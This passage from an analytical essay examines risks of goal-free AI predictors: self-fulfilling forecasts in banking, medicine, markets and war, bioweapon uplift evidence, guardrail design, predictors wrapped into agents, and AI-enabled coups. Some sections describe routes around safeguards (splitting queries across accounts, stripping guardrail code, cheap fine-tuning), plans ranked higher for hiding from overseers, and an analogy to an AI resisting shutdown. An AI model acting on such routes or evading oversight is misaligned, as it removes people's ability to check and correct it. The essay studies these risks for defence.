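A predictor can also contribute to a disaster without making a mistake. People act on forecasts, and their actions can change how likely the predicted event is. In 2020 the computer scientist Juan Carlos Perdomo and his colleagues formalized this effect under the name "performative prediction". *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a distribution shift in response to the model's release. A rain forecast isn't performative, because it doesn't affect whether it rains. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) argues that the effect occurs whenever a prediction concerns people. That is probably too strong, since a forecast that nobody reads changes nothing, but the effect is common.

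### A bank run with two correct forecasts

In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton used a run on a financially sound bank to explain self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose a predictor announces a probability *q* that a bank will fail. If *q* is below 30%, savers leave their money in the bank and it has a 5% chance of failure. If *q* is 30% or more, they withdraw their money and the chance rises to 90%.

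A forecast of 20% would be too high, because savers would stay calm and only 5% of such banks would fail, while a forecast of 50% would be too low. But forecasts of 5% and 90% are both calibrated, so calibration gives no reason to prefer the one that saves the bank.

Other measures of accuracy, such as average squared error, do distinguish the two forecasts, but only because one outcome is more predictable than the other. The error is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 if the predictor announces 5%, and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if it announces 90%. If a run made failure 99% certain, announcing 99% would have an error of about 0.01, and selecting predictors by their accuracy after release would favour the one that causes runs. The training rule that ignores consequences forbids this kind of selection.

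Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because they can defeat themselves (recounted in Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). Suppose a regulator rescues every bank whose announced risk of failure is at least 50%, so that only 10% of those banks fail, while 70% of the others do. No single announced risk is then correct. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that calibrated forecasts can exist even when they influence outcomes. For example, if the risk of failure changes smoothly with the announced risk, some announced risk must equal the risk it produces.

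Perdomo shows that a predictor can handle sudden jumps too, if it may randomise. In the rescue example, it could announce 49.9% two-thirds of the time and 50% otherwise. Half of the banks would fail, which matches the forecasts when they are rounded to whole percentages. He also proves that developers can find such predictors efficiently by observing how people react.

However, he proves that a predictor can pass every calibration test of this kind and still have the largest possible error. Suppose an event always happens with whatever probability the predictor announces. Announcing 50% every time is calibrated but has an average squared error of 0.25, the highest possible in this example. Announcing 0% or 100% is perfectly accurate. If the event is a person's death, the person lives after a forecast of 0% and dies after a forecast of 100%, but both forecasts get the same score.

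### Medical models that confirm themselves

Doctors often use predictions to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The clinic uses each tumour's growth rate to predict six-month survival, and treats only the patients most likely to survive. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the clinic denies the treatment to the patients who would benefit most.

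A hypothetical example shows why the model still looks good. The clinic has 1,000 patients with slow tumours, of whom 60% survive with or without treatment, and 1,000 with fast tumours, of whom 40% survive with treatment and 20% without. When the clinic stops treating the patients with fast tumours, 200 more of them die.

Researchers commonly judge such models by discrimination, which is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Here discrimination rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups now differ more.

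van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting, in which a clinic used to treat everyone or no one and now decides by a threshold that depends on one yes-or-no feature. If the treatment helps every group and the clinic reserves it for patients with a good outlook, discrimination cannot fall. If the clinic used to treat everyone, the new rule harms the group that loses the treatment. Good performance on historical data does not rule this out. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' simulations, discrimination sometimes rose by more than 0.1 under harmful rules.

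A calibration check would expose the problem at first, because the model still predicts 40% survival for fast tumours but only 20% of those patients now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, either doctors treat everyone as before or they have changed treatment only where it makes no difference to the outcome.

Retraining can restore calibration without ending the harm. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a hospital that offers a scarce machine for oxygenating blood only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Its model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital doesn't give such patients the machine, and they die, so the retrained model predicts 0%. Suppose better machines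 could save 30% of them. A forecast of 30% would qualify them for treatment and turn out to be accurate. But the 0% forecast is accurate too, because they die without the machine, and it is the only forecast the hospital's new records support.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, which would leave the model with less to learn from. It is also hard to tell how much harm self-fulfilling predictions do. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that some of them change only how the predicted outcome comes about, as when doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway. Doctors use prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, but this doesn't show that the scores have caused deaths.

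A useful model can look inaccurate because people act on its warnings. If doctors respond to a warning of septic shock early enough to prevent it, the warning looks like a false alarm. A hospital that judges models only by accuracy may therefore keep a harmful one and discard one that saves lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focused mostly on predictive performance, and recommend trials that give the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

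### Portfolio insurance and the 1987 crash

Many American pension funds used portfolio insurance in the 1980s to limit their losses. The strategy used option-pricing theory to calculate how many shares a fund should hold, and funds that followed it sold shares as prices fell. One fund could do this without much effect on the market, but when many did, their sales lowered prices, which led to more sales. If the sales that follow each 1% fall push prices down by another 0.6%, an initial fall of 8% becomes 8/(1 − 0.6) = 20%.

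On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6%. A presidential commission led by Nicholas Brady concluded that portfolio insurers had contributed substantially to the fall, along with traders who sold because they expected further falls. The traders' forecast was right partly because they acted on it. The economist Richard Roll doubted that portfolio insurance was the main cause, since markets also fell sharply in countries where few investors used it.

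The insurers' own model is a less exact example. It assumed that funds could always sell close to the last price, and their sales helped make that assumption false. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, distinguishes cases where people change a market by applying an economic theory from cases where a model's predictions change it.

Published forecasts can influence what they predict. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) cites work by Malik on Zillow, an American property website whose price estimates influence what houses sell for. Another example, from Perdomo, is election forecasts that change turnout, though he doesn't measure the effect. Neither example shows that an AI forecast can move a whole market or decide an election.

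### Predicting as if nobody will see the forecast

One way to avoid self-fulfilling forecasts is to predict what would happen if nobody released the forecast. This gives a single answer, so the predictor doesn't have to choose between 5% and 90%. If savers would stay calm without a forecast, the predictor reports 5%, and they stay calm when that number is released.

This works less well when savers are already nervous. Suppose the bank would have a 35% chance of failing without a forecast. The predictor correctly reports 35%, savers see that this is above 30%, and the chance of failure rises to 90%.

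The radiotherapy clinic has the same problem. Its model learned from patients whose treatment did not depend on its predictions, so its forecast of 40% for fast tumours is correct if nobody uses the model. The harm comes from using that forecast to choose treatments. Doctors need one forecast with treatment and another without it, which Balcarcel and colleagues call "prediction under intervention". In the invented figures, the forecasts would be 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without it for fast tumours, and 60% either way for slow ones, so the clinic would know to withhold radiotherapy from patients with slow tumours. But such forecasts require data from randomised trials, or strong assumptions about why past patients received the treatments they did.

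Predictions of what would happen if no forecast were released are also hard to check. Developers could withhold some forecasts at random and see what happened, but people would then miss warnings that might have protected them.

### Choosing among self-consistent forecasts

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues instead have the scaffold look for a forecast that stays correct after its release. For the bank, it looks for a *q* that satisfies

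*q* = P(failure | the system announces *q*)

The predictor treats the announcement as an intervention, which can affect the future but gives no new evidence about the past. An announcement of 90% can therefore cause a run without raising the predictor's estimate of the chance that the bank's accounts were already bad.

Both 5% and 90% satisfy the equation. Bengio and colleagues propose that the scaffold choose between them using explicit, audited criteria, such as a lower predicted chance of harm. It would announce 5% under that criterion.

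This means the system again chooses between outcomes. The predictor still has no preference, but under the symmetry test the predictor and scaffold together are goal-directed, because they favour the future in which the bank survives. Bengio and colleagues accept this and want any such preference to be in code that people have written and can inspect. I think this is much better than a preference hidden in a neural network, though people still have to decide which outcomes the code should select. For example, if undecided voters will back whichever candidate the forecast puts narrowly ahead, a forecast of a narrow win for either candidate is self-consistent, and whoever writes the selection rule may decide the election.

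If no forecast satisfies the equation, the scaffold can release one that comes close. In the rescue example, the forecast closest to its outcome is just below 50%. Announcing it leads to 70% of banks failing, so it is about 20 percentage points too low. Announcing 50% would bring a rescue and cut failures to 10%, so that forecast would be 40 points too high. A scaffold that only minimised the gap between forecast and outcome would choose the forecast just below 50%, even though more banks would fail.

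The scaffold also needs an accurate estimate of how people will react. If savers in fact panic at 4%, announcing 5% starts the run. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy opportunities for performative prediction and adding the results to the training data. This would help the predictor learn that predictions can affect outcomes, but small experiments probably reveal little about how millions of frightened savers behave.

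Another company's predictor can also make the less harmful prediction inaccurate. If it has already announced 90% and savers are queuing outside the bank, 5% is no longer self-consistent, and an honest system has to give a high probability too. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of several interacting predictors to future work.

### Forecasts of war

Bank runs and market crashes would rarely cause a catastrophe by themselves, partly because governments can insure deposits and exchanges can halt trading. Self-fulfilling medical forecasts could kill more people, because the harm is more likely to be detected late. Suppose hospitals around the world follow a model's predictions and withhold an effective drug from a million patients a year, one in five of whom it would have saved. The model could look accurate while 200,000 people died each year. At that rate, two million deaths would take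 a decade, which is probably long enough for someone to run a trial.

War is more worrying because there may be no time to correct the forecast. Suppose two nuclear states each put their forces on high alert when a predictor gives at least a 20% chance of war within a month. While both stay at normal readiness, the chance is 1%. If one goes on alert, the other fears a first strike and does the same, and the chance rises to 25%. A forecast of either 1% or 25% would therefore be accurate once issued, and a predictor with no goal of causing war could give either.

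If the military used an audited scaffold that correctly predicted both states' reactions, the scaffold would choose the 1% forecast. A guardrail might also withhold the higher forecast. But generals who receive a forecast every morning might take a missing one as a warning, so withholding it may not be the cautious option that Bengio and colleagues assume it is.

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* lists four conditions for a prophecy to fulfil itself, which also apply to forecasts of war. People must find the prediction credible, they must use it, the situation must be sensitive to how they use it, and the predicted outcome must follow. The Soviet RYaN programme met the first condition to some extent, but its scores had no apparent connection to military plans. A warning can also prevent the war it predicts, if it leads a government to open talks or to strengthen its defences enough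 to deter an attack.

I think a forecast is therefore much more likely to worsen an existing crisis than to start a war when relations are calm. Leaders would be more willing to believe it in a crisis, as with the false missile warnings, and a small change in the announced probability might put both sides on alert.

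## Dangerous knowledge given to anyone who asks

Some true answers are dangerous because they tell people how to do harm. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Making a predictor more accurate reduces most of its dangers but increases this one, because instructions for making a weapon have to be correct to work.

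Bostrom sorts these hazards by the kind of information that spreads. A data hazard is specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general approach that a well-prepared person could develop without further help. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which of many published possibilities is the most potent. An attacker has a vast number of options to search, so a short list can help even if every item on it is already public.

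Working instructions for causing harm are equally dangerous whether they come from a library, a criminal or a predictor. The source's goals mainly affect whether it provides those instructions. A chatbot refuses to help with a weapon because its developers trained it to prefer some answers to others. A goal-free predictor has no such preference and gives a terrorist the same answer it gives a vaccine researcher, so any refusal has to come from a safeguard added around it.

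A system that returns only probabilities can still reveal dangerous knowledge, because a user can narrow down a list of options with yes-or-no questions. If each answer halves the list, 20 answers are enough to pick one option out of a million. This favours experts, since a novice wouldn't know what the options are. Scientist AI can also show the intermediate statements behind an estimate, which makes its answers easier to check but would teach the user more.

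### A model of repeated attempts

Almost everyone who tries to kill millions of people will fail, but it may take only one success. If N people try in a year, and each succeeds independently with probability p, then

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and each has a one in 100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is about 1%. If AI help raises each attempt's chance to one in 10,000, the yearly chance becomes 9.5%, or 63% over ten years. Each attempt would still fail 99.99% of the time, so a trial would need tens of thousands of attackers to detect the change.

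An attacker's chance of success, p, depends on materials and skill as well as knowledge. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of working out a method, a 1% chance of getting the materials and a 1% chance of having the skill to use them. Then p is the product of the three, or one in 100,000. A predictor that always supplies a working method raises the first figure to 100% and p to one in 10,000. It can't raise p further without also helping with materials or skill. If half of all attackers could already find a method on their own, perfect answers would only double p.

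Two cases suggest how much the other parts matter. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) recounts that the American weapon designer Ted Taylor once said publicly that there was a very simple way to make a nuclear bomb. At least two people then worked out plausible designs, but as far as anyone knows, nobody built one, perhaps because fissile material is so hard to get. Nielsen also describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with over 10,000 recruits, some of them skilled in science and technology. Its leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse and attacked several times with chemical and biological weapons, but they killed only dozens of people.

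The model also takes N as fixed. The threat of prison and the expectation of failure presumably deter many people from trying. But a system that makes a plan look feasible may raise N. Ten times as many attempts have the same effect as a tenfold rise in p.

The attempts are also not independent if all the attackers rely on one predictor. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that its instructions work, and that p is one in 1,000 if they work and zero if they don't. The average p is still one in 10,000, but the chance of a success in the first year falls from 9.5% to 6.3%. If the instructions work, though, we should expect about one success a year until someone finds a defence.

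### Evidence from laboratory novices

Researchers call the amount by which AI help raises a person's chance of success "uplift". *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a biology laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. The only instructions were a goal for each task.

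Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both a lower chance of success and a much higher one. People with models also tended to get further before failing, and they had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

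The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the DNA assembly task. Much laboratory skill is also easier to show than to describe, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people without models became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that it had.

The pooled estimate for the whole core sequence was a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If the same ratio applied to attackers, a 1% yearly chance of a successful attack would rise to 1.3%, or to 2.3% at the top of the interval. Either increase would be much less worrying than the tenfold rise in the earlier example.

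This result is not very reassuring. Far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The ratio might also be different for a project that almost nobody completes. On the other hand, participants had a working laboratory and an inventory of materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, and the models they tested are now more than a year old.

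Trials that stop at the planning stage can show whether AI helps people write a plan, but not whether they could carry it out. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Anthropic's Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no human uplift trial for any of the six other developers it covered.

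### Developers' assessments of their own models

In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave enough help with weapons to require stronger safeguards, and it released the model with those safeguards, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), its report on the model's abilities and risks.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, while the assessment for CB-2 depends on whether it can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. In the system card for *Claude Fable 5* and Mythos 5 (2026), Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it had not reached CB-2. It called this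 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic thought, with some uncertainty, that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons.

The CB-1 judgment seems to conflict with the laboratory trial, in which novices gained little. The models are newer than those in the trial, which may explain part of the difference. Anthropic also has reason to apply safeguards before anyone has proved them necessary. Its own tests are indirect. Anthropic's list of CB-2 evaluations for Claude Opus 5 includes designing RNA sequences and predicting how well altered virus shells will package their contents. Both skills are useful in medicine, so a high score doesn't show how much the model would help with a weapon. *Review of the CB Risk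 Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends more trials with people, and new tests and risk assessments from outside the company.

Help for experts could matter as much as help for novices, even though there are far fewer experts. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 attackers are novices, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, and ten are experts, each with a one-in-1,000 chance. The yearly chance of a successful attack is about 1.1%. Making every novice ten times as likely to succeed raises it to 2.0%, while doubling the experts' chances raises it to 2.1%.

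Training has given all these models preferences, so they are not goal-free. This matters less here than when a model acts on its own, because the attacker benefits from the content of the answers. A goal-free predictor with the same knowledge could provide much the same help, and would not try to refuse.

### Generators of molecules and genomes

Some goal-free systems produce designs instead of answers. A drug developer may train a model to predict how toxic molecules are, so that chemists can discard the dangerous ones. Someone who wants a poison can use the same predictions to pick the most toxic molecules. The predictions work equally well for both purposes, and the user alone chooses whether to look for safe molecules or toxic ones. A list of candidates is still far from a weapon, because making a molecule is a separate problem.

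Models trained on genetic sequences raise a similar concern. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) discusses Evo 2, which the Arc Institute trained on sequence data from about 128,000 genomes. Its developers left out every virus that infects eukaryotes, a group that includes plants and animals. As a result, the model rates real human viruses as biologically implausible and is very bad at generating them. But the developers warned that further training might undo this protection, and Nielsen thinks it almost certainly would, since the model and its training code are public. Medical researchers have a legitimate reason for such training, because gene therapies often use modified viruses to deliver genes to human cells.

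Nielsen, who is not a biologist, reports that experts disagree widely about how capable these models will become. Some doubt that anyone will soon be able to specify a virus's properties and get a working design.

Leaving out dangerous data can also weaken the guardrail in a system like Scientist AI. The guardrail has to predict which answers would cause harm. If developers remove everything about human viruses from the training data, it may no longer identify answers that would help someone make a virus.

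### When the discovery is new

An attacker could eventually find a published fact elsewhere, so a predictor mainly saves time and effort. That saving can be substantial because, as Nielsen points out, much of what a good scientist does is bring scattered results together. Without the predictor, though, the attacker might have no access at all to a new discovery. Such a discovery might also remove the other obstacles in the attempts model, by replacing a rare material with a common one or a difficult procedure with an easy one.

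In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines an extreme case in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In any large population, a few people would do it out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. If 1,000 people tried each year and half succeeded, they could destroy 500 cities. Bostrom adds that a more destructive weapon could be harder to make and still threaten civilisation. He thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years if five semi-skilled people could spend a year producing a pathogen that could kill billions in a single release.

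Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless governments become much better at preventing crimes and solving global problems together. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

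A discovery can also cause a catastrophe when nobody intends harm. Bostrom includes technologies with a hidden risk, which people use because they reasonably but wrongly believe that the benefits outweigh the dangers. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they correctly concluded that it would not. In 1954, physicists predicted that a bomb called Castle Bravo would yield four to eight megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would add nothing to the explosion. If the atmosphere could have ignited and the earlier physicists had made a similar error, the first test would have ended life on Earth.

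A predictor could make the same kind of mistake about an experiment that nobody has tried. It could also suggest the experiment. Harm from such a mistake challenges the necessity claim more clearly than an attack does, because neither the system nor its users would want the harm.

The first use Bengio and colleagues proposed for Scientist AI in their 2025 paper was to speed up science dramatically. Suppose one discovery in 100,000 is a black ball. By the earlier formula, a world that makes 1,000 discoveries a year has a 1% yearly chance of finding one, and a world that makes 10,000 has a 9.5% chance. But the slower world would eventually make the same discoveries, so the extra speed adds to the total risk only if it leaves people less time to prepare. Nielsen expects that it will, because institutions change more slowly than technology.

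There are good reasons to doubt that the urn contains a black ball. In a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. Another objection is that billions of years of natural chemical and biological experiments haven't destroyed all life. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) replies that random processes explore only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while someone who understands the subject can go straight to the dangerous ones. Nature's record therefore offers limited reassurance about deliberate searches, but Nielsen's argument doesn't show that there is anything to find.

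### Refusing to answer

A guardrail should stop many attackers, especially those who ask directly for a weapon. Bengio and colleagues suggest that misalignment may be part of the reason users can get dangerous knowledge out of current models despite safety training. If so, a guardrail that does not aim to please the user may be harder to get past.

Guardrails also hinder legitimate scientists. Suppose a predictor receives ten million biology questions, 100 of them from attackers. A guardrail that blocks 99% of the attackers' questions and 1% of the others will stop 99 dangerous questions and about 100,000 legitimate ones. Developers could block fewer legitimate questions by checking researchers' identities and giving them fuller access, although an attacker might also be a qualified researcher.

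Refusals can also reveal information. Bostrom observes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. Suppose five of 1,000 ideas for a weapon would work, and a guardrail refuses to discuss those five and 5% of the rest, or about 55 ideas in total. An attacker who picks at random from the refused ideas has about a 9% chance of finding one that works, compared with 0.5% from the full list. A guardrail that refused every question on the topic would reveal much less, but it would block even more legitimate research.

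It is harder to prevent harmless-looking answers from combining into something dangerous. Suppose the guardrail in the 2026 paper blocks any answer that adds more than 0.1 to the log-odds of harm. If each of 50 answers adds 0.09, every answer passes, but together they add 4.5, which multiplies the odds of harm by 90. The scaffold could keep a record of each user's questions and assess them together. This would catch a careless attacker, but someone who spread the questions over several accounts or several companies' systems would be much harder to notice.

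None of these measures helps if someone runs a copy without the guardrail. This is particularly easy with a goal-free predictor, because its refusals come from separate code that the operator can leave out. Current chatbots have refusals trained into the model itself, but these may not be much harder to remove. Nielsen cites work in which a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars on further training that made a public language model far more helpful with dangerous pathogens. Nielsen also expects armed forces and some open-source developers to build versions with fewer restrictions.

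Guardrails are worth having even if some attackers get around them. Suppose AI help would raise p from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, but only 100 of the 1,000 attackers get an unguarded copy. The yearly chance of a successful attack is then 1.9%, instead of the 9.5% it would be if all of them had one. The true benefit is probably smaller, because the attackers who take the trouble to find a copy are likely to be the most capable.

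### What defenders gain

The same knowledge can help people prevent attacks and limit their effects. A predictor that can describe a new pathogen might also help design a test, a drug or a vaccine. Defenders have money, laboratories and legal backing, and a government could give them access to answers that are withheld from the public. If AI made attackers ten times as likely to succeed, and defences then cut their chances by a factor of five, the yearly chance in the original example would rise from 1% to only 2%. With a factor of 20, it would fall to 0.5%.

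Nielsen compares this approach to fire safety, on which the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year by 2014. The spending covers new materials, fire code compliance, and systems that detect and respond to fires. He thinks society deals with fire mainly by making its surroundings safer, and he suggests that buildings could one day protect against disease in a similar way.

Timing is the main difficulty, because a defence has to reach a large part of the population, while an attacker needs only one working method. Even if a predictor designed a vaccine in an afternoon, people would still need months to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of people. Bostrom therefore recommends developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones, so that defences are ready first. This requires researchers to study the worst threats in advance, and he acknowledges that their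 conclusions could also help an attacker.

Some threats may have no good defence except controlling the materials. This has worked fairly well for nuclear weapons because fissile material is scarce and hard to make. It would not work against a weapon made from ordinary household goods, and a predictor that could help defenders look for such a weapon could also help an attacker find it.

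## Goals supplied by the people who use the system

An attacker who gets one missing fact from a predictor still has to work out what to do with it. The predictor can help plan the attack too, even though it has no goals of its own, because planning is largely prediction. Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe planning as reasoning that aims to predict which sequence of actions will be most successful.

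### Choosing from a list of plans

Suppose a woman wants to become mayor and lists 10,000 possible campaign plans. She asks a predictor how likely each one is to win her the election, then carries out the most likely one. Say 9,990 of the plans have a 1% chance of winning and the other ten have a 60% chance. Picking at random would give her about a 1.1% chance. If the predictor's estimates are accurate, choosing this way gives her a 60% chance.

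The predictor only made estimates. A saboteur inside the campaign could use the same 10,000 numbers to push her towards the plan with the lowest estimate. Reversing the goal changes which plan a person picks but none of the estimates, so under the symmetry test the preference is in the person's choice. But together, the predictor and the person select actions for their expected results, as a planner does.

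A campaign with 20 decisions and ten options for each has 10²⁰ possible plans, but she can make the decisions one at a time instead of writing out every plan. For each option, she asks how likely she is to win if she chooses it now and makes the later decisions in the same way. This requires only 200 queries, although the answers are harder to work out because they depend on her future choices.

She can also put the goal into the question and skip the choosing. She asks which plan she followed, given that she won. If she would otherwise have picked a plan at random, then

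P(plan | win) ∝ P(win | plan)

and the ten good plans together get 6/(6 + 99.9), or 5.7% of the probability, up from 0.1%. If she asks which plan she followed given that it won three separate elections like this one, the formula cubes each chance of winning, and the ten good plans get 99.5%. Some predictors generate answers in proportion to their probabilities, and one of these would now almost always return a good plan. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that sampling highly probable plans might mimic the pursuit of a reward and bring back some of its dangers.

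One such danger is a plan that evades correction. Suppose a plan would win the election 70% of the time if nobody interfered, but there is a 30% chance that the campaign's lawyers would stop it, and she would then lose. Its overall chance of winning is 49%. A version that hides the plan from the lawyers has a 70% chance, so it ranks higher, even though she never asked for a way around them. Being stopped lowers the chance of success, which is also why a goal-directed AI might resist shutdown. She can still read the plan and reject it, and she has reason to be careful, since the top plan may also be one that the predictor overrates.

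### Running the choice as a loop

The candidate can hand the whole job to a scaffold that runs in a loop. If the predictor's answer is to send a leaflet to 5,000 voters, the scaffold could send it, add the new polling figures to the text and query the predictor again. Bengio and colleagues point out that a user could build such an agent unintentionally.

Feedback can make the same predictor much more effective. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with a 90% chance of working, and all of them must work. If the campaign sets the whole plan in advance, the plan succeeds about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). If the code checks each step and can retry it once, each step works 99% of the time and the plan succeeds about 82% of the time. This assumes that failures are independent and do no lasting damage, which is often untrue in politics.

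The software becomes goal-directed before it has a loop. A script that prints all 10,000 estimates has no preference among them. If a programmer adds a line that carries out the plan with the highest estimate, the script and predictor together favour her winning over her losing. If the code instead has the predictor work out what someone with her goal would do next, the preference comes from stating the goal and carrying out the answer. In a loop, the goal may be recorded as a single sentence in a text file, and changing "win" to "lose" in that file reverses the system's goal without any retraining. A later section discusses whether such a combination counts as an AI with goals for the purposes of the necessity claim.

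The wording of the query also affects how dangerous the loop is. A query about what an experienced campaign manager would do will mostly return what such managers do, and most of them obey the law. If the code instead searches for the plan most likely to win, nothing keeps that plan close to normal human behaviour. Imitating people can still introduce unstated aims, but it probably rules out many of the strangest plans.

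### An honest answer that recommends building an agent

One objection to Scientist AI is that it could lead people to build dangerous agents even if nobody put it in a loop. If someone asks how to cure cancer, an honest answer may be a plan that includes building an AI agent to do the research. Scientist AI would recommend the agent only because the plan was likely to work, not because it preferred a world with such an agent in it.

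Scientist AI's guardrail can withhold dangerous answers. The system also returns the probability of an answer that someone has proposed, so it doesn't suggest a research programme unprompted. This safeguard is weak, because a user can ask how likely each of a thousand approaches is to produce a cure within ten years. If the most likely one is an autonomous research agent, the user has still received the same advice.

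The guardrail should work better, particularly if the agent is obviously dangerous. But the rule in the 2026 paper only limits how much an answer adds to the odds of harm, however high those odds already are. Suppose the chance of human extinction is already 2% because other companies may build such agents anyway, and this answer would raise it to 2.1%. That adds only 0.05 to the log-odds, so a guardrail with the earlier threshold of 0.1 would release the answer. Yet an extra 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. Designers could set a much lower threshold for extinction, but that would block a great deal of ordinary research.

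Bengio and colleagues state in their 2026 paper that its guarantees do not rule out using the predictor as part of an agentic system. As with the choice among self-consistent forecasts, they want any such agency placed where people can audit it.

But an auditor can't tell from the goal "win the election" that the best plan involves deceiving the lawyers, and an operator with a harmful goal has no reason to let an auditor see the code. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that bad actors might turn a Scientist AI into an unguarded agent for military or economic purposes, and that this could lead to loss of control. They thought defending against such a system might require a safe superintelligent agent, which nobody knows how to build.

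### Seizing power with fewer people

The most serious case is probably when the person supplying the goal already runs a government, an army or an AI company and wants more power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, but that sufficiently advanced AI could replace all of them.

A rough calculation shows how much protection this dependence can give. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people to follow illegal orders, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If machines do most of the work and the coup needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90%. Real decisions are less independent, because people are more willing to join a coup they expect to succeed. Davidson and colleagues also note that coups have succeeded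 with just a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening.

Some steps in a seizure of power require only prediction. In a country of 50 million adults, 50,000 people might be willing to organise resistance. A predictor that identifies 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce a list of about 545,000 names. Only about 8% of those listed would be organisers, so the list would be useless to an honest court, but it may satisfy a ruler willing to persecute innocent people. If one officer can watch ten people, the ruler would need about 54,000 officers to watch everyone on the list, rather than five million to watch every adult. The predictor would therefore greatly reduce the number of people whose cooperation the ruler needs.

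Prediction could also help a plotter choose accomplices. If the plotter could pick 1,000 people from a large army who each had only a one in 10,000 chance of exposing the coup, the chance that nobody exposes it would rise from one in 23,000 to 90%, even without robots. Rulers have long tried to screen for loyalty, with mixed results, and soldiers may not know in advance whether they would fire on a crowd. A predictor trained on people's messages and records might do better, but probably not that much better.

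Propaganda, political strategy and the search for loopholes in a constitution also depend largely on predicting how voters, rivals and judges will react. Other steps require action, such as guarding the parliament, breaking into computer networks and keeping power stations running during a general strike. A predictor in a loop could do the computer work. It might also direct robots, but only if someone had already built them and put them into service.

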